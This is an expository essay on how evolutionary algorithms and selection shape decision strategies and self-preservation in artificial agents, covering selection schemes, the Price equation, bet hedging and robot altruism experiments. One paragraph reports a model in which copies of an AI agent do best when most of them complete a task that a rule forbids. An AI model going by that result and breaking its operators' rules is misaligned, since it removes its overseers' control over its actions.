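# Evolutionary selection as an explanation of adaptive decision strategies in artificial agents

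## How evolutionary algorithms and natural selection work

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies candidate solutions with changes and keeps those that score or survive best. The candidates can be timetables, crew schedules or artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense something of their surroundings and act on it. With agents, the algorithm copies and changes a strategy, a heritable rule that maps what an agent senses or remembers to what it does. After many rounds, the resulting agents often act in ways that keep themselves or their lineage (an agent together with its ancestors and descendants) going, even where no programmer wrote such behaviour in. Selection is the obvious explanation, but how much it explains is disputed, and the answer depends on details of the mechanism.

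According to Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing*, the idea of solving problems by Darwinian means dates from the 1950s, and three groups independently put it into practice in the 1960s. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple programs that switch between a fixed set of internal states, and John Holland developed the genetic algorithm, which works on strings of bits. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies for tuning lists of real numbers. Researchers did not come to treat the three methods as variants of one technology until the early 1990s. Evolutionary robotics grew out of work done in the same years by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada in Lausanne, who evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot called the Khepera, and by a group at the University of Sussex, who did the same for a robot that hung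 from a gantry.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

The experimenter first encodes a strategy as data that a program can copy and alter. This data is the genome, or genotype, and the behaving agent it specifies is the phenotype. A genome can be a single number. For example, four simulated robots might earn points for work and stop when their batteries run out. Each robot's genome is the battery level at which it stops working and goes to recharge: 10% for robot A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 40% for D.

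Experiments usually need a genome with more than one number. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved players for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player's genome describes a machine with several internal states, which act as its memory. Every state prescribes a move, and a table gives the probability of switching from one state to another after the opponent cooperates or defects.

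An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of agents, normally a random one. The agents run, and a fitness function scores what they did. In Kuan and Salecha's set-up, each of 20 machines played every other, making 190 pairings, and a machine's score was the sum of its payoffs: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Eiben and Schoenauer say that this evaluation takes up 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, and that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains.

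Engineers tend to call an individual's score its "fitness", while biologists define fitness as the expected number of copies an individual leaves in the next generation. These differ because the same score can lead to quite different numbers of copies, depending on how the procedure picks parents.

Under roulette-wheel selection, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Tournament selection draws a few agents at random and takes the best. Truncation selection takes only the top scorers. Suppose the four robots score 1, 2, 3 and 10 points. The table gives each robot's chance of being the parent on a single draw, for a tournament of two (drawn with replacement) and for truncation to the top half.

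| Robot | Charges at | Score | Roulette wheel | Tournament | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 0 |
| C | 30% | 3 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 8/16 |
| D | 40% | 10 | 10/16 | 7/16 | 8/16 |

Roulette-wheel selection is sensitive to how the experimenter scores the agents. Adding 100 points to every score cuts D's chance from 62.5% to about 26%, barely ahead of A's 24%. The tournament and truncation columns don't change, because those methods use only the order of the scores. This sensitivity can make roulette-wheel selection too strong or too weak. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that a single outstanding individual can take over the population in a very short time. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, found that selection pressure fades as the population improves and the scores bunch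 together. For 256 agents with evenly spread scores, their formulas give about 1,400 generations before copies of the best agent fill all places but one. Under ranking selection, which allots copies by rank, the figure is between 10 and 11, and a tournament of two gives the same performance in expectation. Larger tournaments increase the pressure further, as *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) points out.

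Once the parents are chosen, the procedure copies their genomes and changes the copies. Mutation alters a single genome at random, for instance by flipping an occasional bit or adding a little noise to a number. When the genome consists of probabilities, they have to sum to one, so Kuan and Salecha add a random amount to one probability and subtract the same amount from another. Recombination, or crossover, builds a new genome from parts of two parents. Holland's followers thought recombination was essential, while Fogel's school and the German school originally did without it. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, most practitioners now think that whether it is needed depends on the problem.

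The last step is replacement. In some algorithms, the offspring replace all the parents. In others, parents and offspring compete for the same places, so a good parent can stay for many generations. This difference matters for self-preservation because, under full replacement, every agent is removed at the end of its generation whatever it does, and only its lineage can persist. The only benefit a robot then gets from guarding its battery is a better score during the test.

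Kuan and Salecha tested nine combinations of rules for choosing parents and survivors, running 30 simulations of each. When only top scorers survived, cooperation emerged consistently, with average payoffs near the 3 points of full mutual cooperation. When survivors were chosen at random, cooperation failed to dominate, even if only top scorers became parents. The game, genome and mutation rule were the same throughout, so the selection scheme alone accounts for the difference. The populations had only 20 members and played a single game, so the results are limited evidence about cooperation in general.

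### Lewontin's conditions

Nothing so far shows that the procedure shares more than vocabulary with natural selection. The usual test comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

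The third principle, that fitness must be heritable, is stricter than necessary. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones for only one generation. If height is heritable, the next generation is taller on average, even though tall individuals no longer have more offspring. Only the trait needs to be heritable, and Lewontin's later wording requires no more than that.

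An evolutionary algorithm satisfies all three. Random starting genomes supply the variation, and mutation and recombination renew it. Scoring, the choice of parents and replacement together supply differential fitness. Heredity comes from copying the genome. One can also watch what happens when a condition fails:

- If the population crowds into one small region of the possible genomes, variation runs out and the search stalls. Practitioners call this premature convergence.
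- If parents and survivors are both a random draw, differential fitness is gone. Kuan and Salecha ran this as their control, and average payoffs clustered around 2.5, with no systematic drift towards cooperation or defection.
- If mutations are too large, offspring no longer resemble their parents, and the algorithm degenerates into what Eiben and Schoenauer describe as a random walk.

Lewontin was explicit that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance. Genes would do, and so would cultural transmission. Nor do they require a struggle over scarce resources: two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster. On this reading a population of programs qualifies as readily as a population of finches. (Whether it matters that an experimenter controls who reproduces is a separate question, and a contested one.)

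Variation, heredity and selective pressures do not guarantee change, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses populations in which each of two types does better when it is rare. Such a population settles at a stable mixture of the two types, even though all three conditions are still present. Agents that play games against each other can easily end up in this position, because the value of a strategy depends on what the others do.

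### Fitness functions and implicit fitness

In the robot and Prisoner's Dilemma examples, the experimenters defined a fitness function, a score that determines which agents the procedure copies. Kuan and Salecha scored each agent by its total payoff over all opponents. If they had rewarded the margin of victory over each opponent instead, the same machines would have been under different selection pressure.

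Selection can also work without a score. Fitness is then implicit, meaning that copying success follows from surviving and reproducing in an environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and an RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutant molecules copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. In 41 minutes with the chemical, if supplies last, the original doubles 10 times and the mutant about 20, so the ratio of mutants to originals rises by a factor of roughly 1,400. The experimenters set the conditions but did not rank the molecules, whose success depended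 on how quickly they were copied.

Differences in reproduction speed are easy to overlook when thinking in terms of generations. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism in which every individual splits into exactly two, one type after a day and the other after two days. The faster type multiplies by 2 every day and the slower by about 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the faster type takes over even though individuals of both types have the same number of offspring. Such a difference cannot arise in an algorithm with fixed generations, because the experimenter determines when every agent reproduces. In a system with implicit fitness, agents can outcompete others simply by copying themselves faster.

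Implicit fitness has to be calculated afterwards. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, observes that fitness values are not built into nature. There are only successive populations and the lines of descent between them, from which an observer can calculate how fit each type was.

### How quickly a better strategy spreads

Small reproductive advantages compound over generations. Suppose 1% of the agents in a population have the strategy "seek food when energy is low", and each leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 left by a rival without it. Assume also that copying is faithful and that the advantage stays the same however common the strategy becomes.

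The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, the number of agents with the strategy divided by the number without. They start at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies the top of that fraction by 1.2 and the bottom by 1.0, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every time, which is what Goldberg and Deb's exact solution for roulette-wheel selection gives when there are two types. The strategy reaches half the population when the odds reach 1, that is, when

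$$1.2^{t} = 99, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.2} \approx 25.2$$

or in about 25 generations. Most of that time passes with little to see. After 10 generations the strategy has reached just under 6% of the population, and after 20 about 28%. It passes half around generation 25, and by generation 50 it stands at about 99%.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the strategy spreads at its expected rate. In a population of 100, however, the initial 1% is a single agent. If the number of copies each agent leaves varies randomly around an average of 1.2, following a Poisson distribution, a line that begins with one agent dies out about 69% of the time despite its advantage. The second assumption is that the ratio stays at 1.2. This is reasonable for a robot alone with its charger, but much less so for agents that compete for the same food, because the strategy may lose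 its advantage once every agent has it.

### The Price equation

Few traits are all-or-nothing, and few copies are perfect. For the general case biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the average of any trait between parents and offspring into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

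Here $z$ is a parent's trait value, $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number of copies. $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average trait, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in trait between a parent and the average of its offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with higher $z$ tend to leave more copies, and E is the average over all parents.

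The covariance, or selection term, measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The transmission term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. It includes the effects of mutation and anything else that makes offspring unlike their parents, which would include learning if agents could write what they learned into the genome.

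The four robots, A to D, have charging thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a full battery, an average of 25. Suppose A leaves no copies, B and C leave one each and D leaves two, an average of 1. Mutation gives B's offspring a threshold of 16, while C's offspring keeps its parent's threshold of 30. D's two offspring have thresholds of 40 and 36, on average 2 percentage points below D's.

The covariance is the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the product of the two averages:

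$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{0\cdot10 + 1\cdot20 + 1\cdot30 + 2\cdot40}{4} - 1\cdot25 = 32.5 - 25 = 7.5$$

The transmission term is

$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \frac{1\cdot(-4) + 1\cdot0 + 2\cdot(-2)}{4} = -2$$

Robot A adds nothing to this sum because it has no offspring that mutation could affect. The two terms add up to a rise of 5.5, from 25 to 30.5, which matches the average of 16, 30, 40 and 36. Perfect copying would have raised the average to 32.5, so mutation lowered it by 2 points.

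*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the selection term can also be calculated from the expected number of copies, which removes the effect of chance. The term then measures selection pressure. With the probabilities in the table above and four draws per generation, it is 6.25 for the tournament, 8.75 for the roulette wheel and 10 for truncation. If roulette-wheel draws had produced the population of four, its selection term of 7.5 would mean that D had, by chance, received slightly fewer copies than expected.

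The two terms often have opposite effects, with selection improving a trait and faulty transmission degrading it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats this balance in detail. If the effects cancel exactly, the trait's average stays constant while selection continues at full strength. A flat line on a graph of an evolved behaviour is therefore poor evidence that selection has stopped acting on it.

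The example of the spreading strategy is a special case of the Price equation. Each agent has a trait value of 1 if it has the strategy and 0 if not. If copying is faithful, the transmission term is zero and, as *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out, the change in the strategy's share equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness (copies left, divided by the average). The share rises by about 0.2 percentage points in the first generation and by about 4.5 when the population is evenly split. The rise is slow at first because nearly all agents are alike, which leaves little variation for selection to work on.

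Researchers disagree about how much the equation explains. Frank called it a mathematical tautology, meaning that it re-expresses total change in an equivalent and useful form. Critics, including Nowak and Highfield, then used the word as a criticism. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner accepts the comparison but argues that the remark is exactly the right answer for someone who does not yet know what the game is about. In his view, the equation defines selection, and making a prediction also requires a model of the particular case.

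The critics' point matters in practice for artificial agents. A positive covariance between charging threshold and number of copies shows that robots with high thresholds left more descendants, but not why. Perhaps charging early kept them running, or perhaps they also happened to inherit better steering. To find out, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by changing the threshold and leaving the rest of the genome alone.

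The three main positions in the debate about evolved agents accept the same arithmetic but disagree about what explains the covariance between traits and reproductive success. The first holds that selection is enough: copying, variation and differential success produce strategies for persisting, even if the agents do not learn or represent goals. The second holds that selection matters most indirectly, by producing agents that learn, so that much of the adaptation happens within a lifetime. The third holds that selection cannot account for autonomy, because being copied for its behaviour does not make an agent produce and maintain the conditions of its own existence.

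## The case that selection alone produces strategies for persisting

The view that selection is enough starts from the fact that Lewontin's principles don't specify what evolving things are made of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account of evolution on this feature. He described natural selection as an algorithm, a series of simple steps that require no understanding and work the same way whatever carries them out, as long division works the same in pencil or chalk. This independence from the material is usually called substrate neutrality. If natural selection has it, programs can evolve strategies for persisting just as organisms do.

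In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) similarly argue from an experiment with simulated robots that a basic principle of natural selection also holds for "synthetic organisms" with heritable properties. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, extend the claim to current AI systems, which replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources.

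A population of programs might need energy to run, with each program following a random rule about when to look for more. Some programs run out before they leave any copies, and their rules disappear. The survivors pass on their rules with small changes, and selection acts on those changes in the same way. After many generations, nearly every program looks for energy before it runs out. Nobody designed the programs to stay alive, and none of them has to represent survival as a goal, though an observer who saw only the last generation might conclude that somebody had designed them to. Selection has to be repeated to build up a strategy that would almost never arise by chance in a single step, because one round can only pick the best of the rules that chance has supplied.

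The argument so far covers only energy. Modelling it shows that selection favours strategies that look irrational for the agents that carry them.

### The Brennan-Lo model

Brennan and Lo (2012) study very simple decision-makers in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*. Each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between action a and action b. It has no senses or memory. It takes action a with probability $f$ and action b otherwise, and its offspring inherit $f$ unchanged.

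In their example, animals nest either in a valley (action a) or on a plateau (action b). In a sunny generation, every valley nest produces $m$ offspring, while the heat kills all the young on the plateau. In a rainy generation, the valley floods and only the plateau nests produce offspring, again $m$ each. Each generation is sunny with probability $p$, and all the animals experience the same weather.

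Consider a large lineage in which every member has the same $f$. A fraction $f$ of its members nest in the valley, so the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ in a sunny generation and $m(1-f)$ in a rainy one. After $t$ generations, $k$ of them sunny, its size is

$$N_t = N_0\,(mf)^{k}\,\big(m(1-f)\big)^{t-k}$$

Taking the logarithm of $N_t/N_0$ and dividing by $t$ gives the average log growth per generation. In the long run the share of sunny generations, $k/t$, approaches $p$, so the growth rate approaches

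$$G(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The slope of this curve is $p/f - (1-p)/(1-f)$, which is zero only at $f = p$. The curve has a single peak, so this point is its maximum. If the valley succeeds 75% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage nests there 75% of the time.

Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching and have long regarded it as a mistake. Someone guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should always guess heads, yet many people guess heads about 75% of the time. Brennan and Lo cite similar findings in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

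The table covers the case $p = 0.75$ and $m = 2$. The middle columns show the factor by which a lineage grows in one generation of each kind, and over four generations of which three are sunny. The last column is for a variant in which each individual has its own weather.

| $f$ | Sunny | Rainy | Four generations | Log growth, shared weather | Log growth, separate weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
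| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.038 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | extinction | 0.405 |

When all individuals face the same weather, the matching lineage grows by about 14% per generation, and the lineage that chooses the valley 90% of the time grows by about 4%. The lineage that chooses the valley half the time stays the same size, and the lineage that always chooses it dies out in the first rainy generation.

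This result is awkward for the usual definition of fitness as an expected number of copies. By that definition, the always-valley individual is the fittest of the four, averaging 1.5 offspring against 1.25 for a member of the matching lineage. After 20 generations, the expected size of the always-valley lineage is about 3,300 times its starting size. But that average combines a 0.3% chance of growing a millionfold with a 99.7% chance of extinction. A matching lineage typically gets 15 sunny generations out of 20 and grows to about 14 times its starting size.

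Biologists use the geometric mean of the growth factors when good and bad luck affect a whole lineage at once. Investors know the same rule as the Kelly criterion, a way of dividing money between bets so that it grows fastest in the long run. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that the rule is better justified in biology than in finance. Investors have a reason to follow it only if they have a particular attitude to risk, whereas a population comes to follow it because lineages that don't follow it fall behind.

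Brennan and Lo also simulated five lineages with ten founders each, $p = 0.75$ and three offspring per success. The always-valley lineage led for 13 generations and reached 15.9 million members, about 500 times as many as the matching lineage. It rained in generation 14, and every member of the always-valley lineage died. By generation 25 the matching lineage had 174 million members and the lineage at 0.9 had 7.2 million. These final sizes somewhat overstate the matching lineage's advantage. The growth factors imply that each lineage had its own sequence of weather, and that the matching lineage had only about three rainy generations in 25, when about six would be expected.

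The 13 good generations matter as much as the extinction. If rain came once in 100 generations on average, the always-valley lineage would last about 100 generations, and an experimenter who stopped after 50 would probably judge it the most successful. Small errors also persist for a long time. A lineage with $f = 0.8$ grows only about 0.7% more slowly per generation than the matching lineage, so selection takes hundreds of generations to remove it.

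The result also holds when populations cannot grow freely, as is usually the case in an evolutionary algorithm. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) track two competing lineages by their shares of the population. In a sunny generation, a lineage's share is multiplied by its $f$ divided by the population's average $f$, and in a rainy one by its $1-f$ divided by the average of $1-f$. The number of offspring, $m$, cancels out. The outcome then depends on which lineage has the higher log growth rate, so matching wins in a population of fixed size too.

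### Shared and independent risks

Everything so far depends on the weather being the same for everyone. Suppose instead that each individual nests in its own small valley or on its own plateau, with its own independent chance of sun. In a large lineage, about 75% of the members then get sun in every generation, and the lineage grows by the factor

$$m\,\big[\,pf + (1-p)(1-f)\,\big]$$

each time. With $m = 2$ and $p = 0.75$ this is 1.5 for the always-valley lineage and 1.25 for the matching one. The best choice for the individual is now the best choice for the lineage as well, because there is no generation in which everyone is unlucky.

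Biologists call the matching lineage's behaviour bet hedging. The lineage does worse on average but is protected against a loss that would hit all its members together, which is an advantage only if such a loss is possible.

Copies of a computer program are an obvious case in which selection alone could produce a strategy for persisting. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to copies of an AI agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule that forbids it. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, and only rewarded copies reproduce. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task. A copy that chooses the task with 80% probability earns a reward 68% of the time, while one that always chose it would earn a reward 80% of the time.

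The same work shows that exact matching is fragile. If all copies face a common state in only half of the generations and separate states in the rest, the best share for the task rises from 0.80 to 0.88. If the state is common one time in ten, the best share is 0.97. Matching also assumes that a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no offspring. If copies that break the rule keep a tenth of their offspring when the environment rewards conduct, the best share is 0.89, and if they keep a fifth or more, the lineage does best by always choosing the task. These results support only the more modest claim that severe losses shared by a whole lineage favour some diversity within it.

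Cognitive limits are a rival explanation of why humans match. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) evolved simulated animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next element of a repeating sequence, and looked for the cause of matching in the animals' cognitive limits. The Brennan-Lo result shows that selection can produce matching without any cognition, but it does not show that people came to match this way.

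### A population that adapts without learners

Supporters of the view have a further argument from the same model. Start with many lineages whose values of $f$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the population's average is 0.5. Nobody learns, and every lineage keeps its $f$ for ever. After $n$ generations with $k$ sunny ones, the size of each lineage is proportional to

$$f^{k}(1-f)^{n-k}$$

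This is also the probability that someone who believed the chance of sun to be $f$ would have given to that sequence of weather. Lineages whose $f$ fits the record have grown, and the others have shrunk. Weighted by size, the population's average strategy is now

$$\bar f_n = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If 15 of the first 20 generations were sunny, the average has moved from 0.5 to 16/22, or about 0.73.

A person who began with no idea how often it was sunny, watched for 20 generations and updated by Bayes' rule would reach exactly the same estimate. Brennan and colleagues describe the general equivalence, in which the starting mix of lineages corresponds to the prior belief and their relative growth corresponds to the evidence. An observer who saw only the population's average behaviour could not tell whether individuals were learning or unsuited ones were dying out.

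This is perhaps the best argument for the position, because it removes the most natural reason to think that adaptive behaviour requires an adaptive agent. However, the match with this simple counting rule requires an even starting mix (or another from the same mathematical family) and choices that either succeed or fail completely. More importantly, the population acquires its information through the failure of the lineages that chose wrongly.

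### Experiments on evolved decision-making

The individuals in the Brennan-Lo model ignore their surroundings. *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (Kvam, Cesario and colleagues, 2015) describes evolved agents that had to use information. Each agent received a stream of two-bit signals from one of two sources and had to identify the source. In the easiest condition, one source sent a 0 in the left position 90% of the time and a 1 in the right position 90% of the time, and the other source did the opposite. In the hardest condition, the figure was 60%, so a single signal gave little information. An agent could take up to 100 signals before answering and scored one point for a correct answer.

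Kvam and colleagues evolved populations of 100 agents. Each agent's brain had 16 on-off nodes, joined by logic gates that its genome specified. Each agent made 100 decisions, and roulette-wheel selection based on the number of correct answers determined the parents of the next generation. They ran 100 populations for 10,000 generations under each of 63 combinations of difficulty and minimum waiting time.

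Most populations became almost perfect at the task, but their brains and strategies differed with its difficulty. All began with 25 to 30 brain connections and lost some in the first few hundred generations. Populations in easy environments kept losing connections and ended with 15 to 20, while those in hard environments gained them, reached almost 35, and were apparently still gaining at the end. Agents from easy environments relied mainly on the last signals before they answered. Those from hard environments weighed a longer series of signals more evenly, much like a decision-maker who adds up evidence until it passes a threshold.

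The score did not penalize large brains, so something else must have caused the loss of connections in the easy environments. One possible cause is mutation, because a circuit with fewer connections has fewer places where a copying error can do damage. Selection also fell short when the task was hard and agents could answer early, with accuracy reaching only 82%.

Kvam and colleagues never told the agents how to decide, yet the agents evolved decision procedures suited to their environments. The experiment supports the general claim that selection can produce decision procedures, but it is only indirectly relevant to persistence because the agents were scored on accuracy.

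Risk aversion is more relevant, because an agent that avoids gambling with its life looks as if it valued its life. Hintze, Olson and colleagues examined when selection produces risk aversion in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), published in a journal in 2015 as *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation*. Each simulated agent gambled once. Its genome was a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and it won $1/x$ with probability $x$ and nothing otherwise. An agent with $x = 1$ was certain to get 1, while an agent with $x = 0.1$ had a one-in-ten chance of getting 10. The average payoff was 1 in every case, and the agents' gambles were independent. One would expect selection to favor no particular value of $x$, leaving it to drift around 0.5.

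In 1,000 runs with populations of 100, $x$ instead averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, so the agents had become risk-averse. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, risk aversion was weak or absent.

The reason is that the number of places is fixed. Suppose 99 agents score 1 each and a gambler with $x = 0.1$ wins 10. The gambler now holds 10/109 of the roulette wheel, so it gets about 9.2 of the next 100 places instead of 10. Since it wins only one time in ten, it averages 0.92 copies, where a safe agent in its place would average 1. In a population of 10,000, the same gambler averages 0.999. A big win raises the total that every score is divided by, but this matters only if the winner makes up a noticeable part of the population. Hintze and colleagues use an approximation from the geneticist John Gillespie, in which the penalty is the variance of the payoff divided by the population size. It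 gives nearly the same numbers as this calculation, although their simulations were best matched by about half the effect it estimates.

This also explains why risk aversion came back when the researchers divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, even when half of each group moved to other groups every generation. The agents still competed for places within a small group, so the size of the whole population made no difference.

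Two other changes weakened the effect. Adding a guaranteed payoff to the gamble meant that losing was no longer fatal. Repeating the gamble many times let good and bad luck average out, though small populations still evolved some risk aversion with ten gambles per lifetime. *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (Fan, Tao and Li, 2022) proposes a theory with a similar pattern, in which selection favours extreme risk aversion in crucial decisions and near indifference to risk in trivial ones.

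Selection does not always favour caution. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found that the way one generation replaces another, the population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime can all change which attitude to risk wins, sometimes in unexpected ways. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, found an advantage for risk-seeking. Their agents chose between gambles that differed in average value. With 15 competing strategies, a risk-neutral one did best if agents chose consistently, and a risk-seeking one did best if their choices were noisy. With 1,000 random strategies in each of 10,000 simulated environments, risk-seeking strategies tended to win. In that model, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' rewards, so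 a lost gamble reduces it only slightly, whereas in the main experiment of Hintze and colleagues a lost gamble leaves an agent with no offspring.

### Individuals, lineages and genes

In the Brennan-Lo model, the strategy that selection produces helps the lineage persist but makes its individual members less likely to succeed. A member of the matching lineage succeeds 62.5% of the time, when it could have succeeded 75% of the time. In each rainy generation, three-quarters of the members leave no offspring, and the quarter on the plateau continue the lineage. Brennan and Lo suggest that this could be a primitive kind of altruism.

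Cases of outright sacrifice go further. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours an act that costs the actor $c$ and gives others a benefit $b$, both measured in fitness. The act spreads if

$$rb - c > 0$$

where $r$ is the relatedness between the actor and those it helps. Relatedness is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals who are no more alike than any two members of the population. If sharing food costs 1 and benefits others by 4, sharing should spread whenever $r$ is above 0.25.

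Costs and benefits are very hard to measure in nature, so Waibel and colleagues used simulated robots. They placed eight robots, each no more than 4 centimetres long, in an arena with eight food items and a white wall. A robot that pushed an item to the wall could keep a reward of $c$ or give it up, in which case the other seven split a reward of $b$. A neural network controlled each robot's wheels and its decision to share, and the robot's genome consisted of the network's 33 connection weights. The population of 1,600 robots, divided into 200 groups, evolved for 500 generations.

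The researchers set relatedness by cloning. A group with $r = 1$ had eight copies of one robot, a group with $r = 0$ had eight robots drawn at random, and groups with intermediate values had a mixture of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, which made 25 treatments with 20 populations each.

At the start, robots shared about half of their food. By the end, they shared nearly all of it where $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and almost none where it was smaller. Where $r$ equalled $c/b$, Hamilton's rule implies that selection favors neither more sharing nor less. In those treatments the average stayed near one half, and individual populations drifted widely in both directions, as expected if only chance was acting on them.

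Clones share because their common genome scores higher when they all do. If an item is worth 1 when kept and 4 when shared, each robot in a group of eight sharing clones receives on average 4 from the other seven for every item it gives away, compared with 1 per item if they all keep their food. In a group of unrelated robots, a robot that keeps its food gets its own reward as well as its portion of what the others share, so the keepers do better.

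The robots reached this result with very simple brains and without recognising their relatives. Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome even though the experiment violated several of the assumptions behind it. The rule's original derivation assumes that mutations have small effects, but in the two treatments that the researchers examined closely, more than 40% of single mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. The effect of a mutation also depended on the rest of the genome in nearly 60% of cases. However, Waibel and colleagues chose $b$ and $c$ themselves and made the rewards additive, so the experiment tests the rule's logic but gives little evidence of how often real environments favour sacrifice.

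Other robot experiments had similar results. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier version in which a robot could push small tokens to benefit itself or help another robot push a large one to benefit the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens and related robots evolved to push the large ones. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help it in all ten simulations. Robots with random partners evolved to help less often than they would have by accident.

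Waibel's robots sacrificed part of their score, which lowered their expected number of copies. This did not shorten their lives, because every robot lasted exactly one generation. In animals, by contrast, helping others can reduce survival. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, report that birds that help raise the young of others reduce their own chances of survival by doing so.

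The sharing robots preserve the genes they have in common with their clones, even though each act of sharing reduces both their own score and the number of copies they can expect to leave. The individual, its descendants and its genes usually benefit from the same behaviour, which is why most evolved agents look after themselves. When no single behaviour benefits all three, selection favours whatever increases the number of copies of the heritable strategy. An argument that an agent will try to preserve itself because it evolved must therefore also show that the agent's own survival leads to more copies of its strategy than the alternatives would.

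### What the position still has to show

The Brennan-Lo model predicts the winning strategy from the chance of sun alone, before any evolution has taken place, and Hamilton's rule predicted the threshold for sharing before the robot experiment began. Either prediction could have failed, which is a reasonably good answer to the common complaint that the argument amounts to "whatever persists, persists." Without such a model, the complaint is fair, because the fact that today's agents descend from agents that were copied doesn't explain why they behave as they do.

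It is harder to explain where the strategies come from, because selection can change how common a strategy is but cannot spread one that nobody has. Lo and Zhao point out in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that a population in which nobody carries the better strategy will never adapt without mutation. In the experiments, mutation supplied the new variants, but the researchers decided which variants it could produce. Hintze's agents, for example, could evolve any attitude to a single gamble but nothing else. A supporter of the position can reply that adding mutation concedes little, because mutation is as blind as selection. The mutations themselves are blind, but this is less obviously true of the genome, the sensors and the list of possible actions, because somebody designed them.

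The experiments also leave open whether persistence would evolve if nobody scored the agents. Kvam's agents reproduced according to correct answers, Hintze's according to winnings and Waibel's according to food. The researchers chose each score as a stand-in for success in life. The argument about programs that run out of energy concerns implicit fitness, where success is only surviving long enough to make copies, so it needs evidence from systems that work that way.

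Finally, every strategy in these models and experiments stays fixed for life. That works if the environment stays the same for many generations, or varies in a steady pattern that a fixed strategy can match. If conditions change permanently within a lifetime, individuals with the wrong strategy cannot change it, and the population recovers only as fast as other lineages replace them. An agent that could change its own strategy could adapt without being replaced.

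## The case that selection works by producing agents that learn

Supporters of the second position in the debate argue that agents benefit from changing strategy within their lifetimes. They agree that selection shapes evolved agents, but they think it seldom determines good behaviour directly. They hold that selection mostly shapes what an agent finds rewarding and how it learns, and that learning then adapts the agent's behaviour to the conditions it meets.

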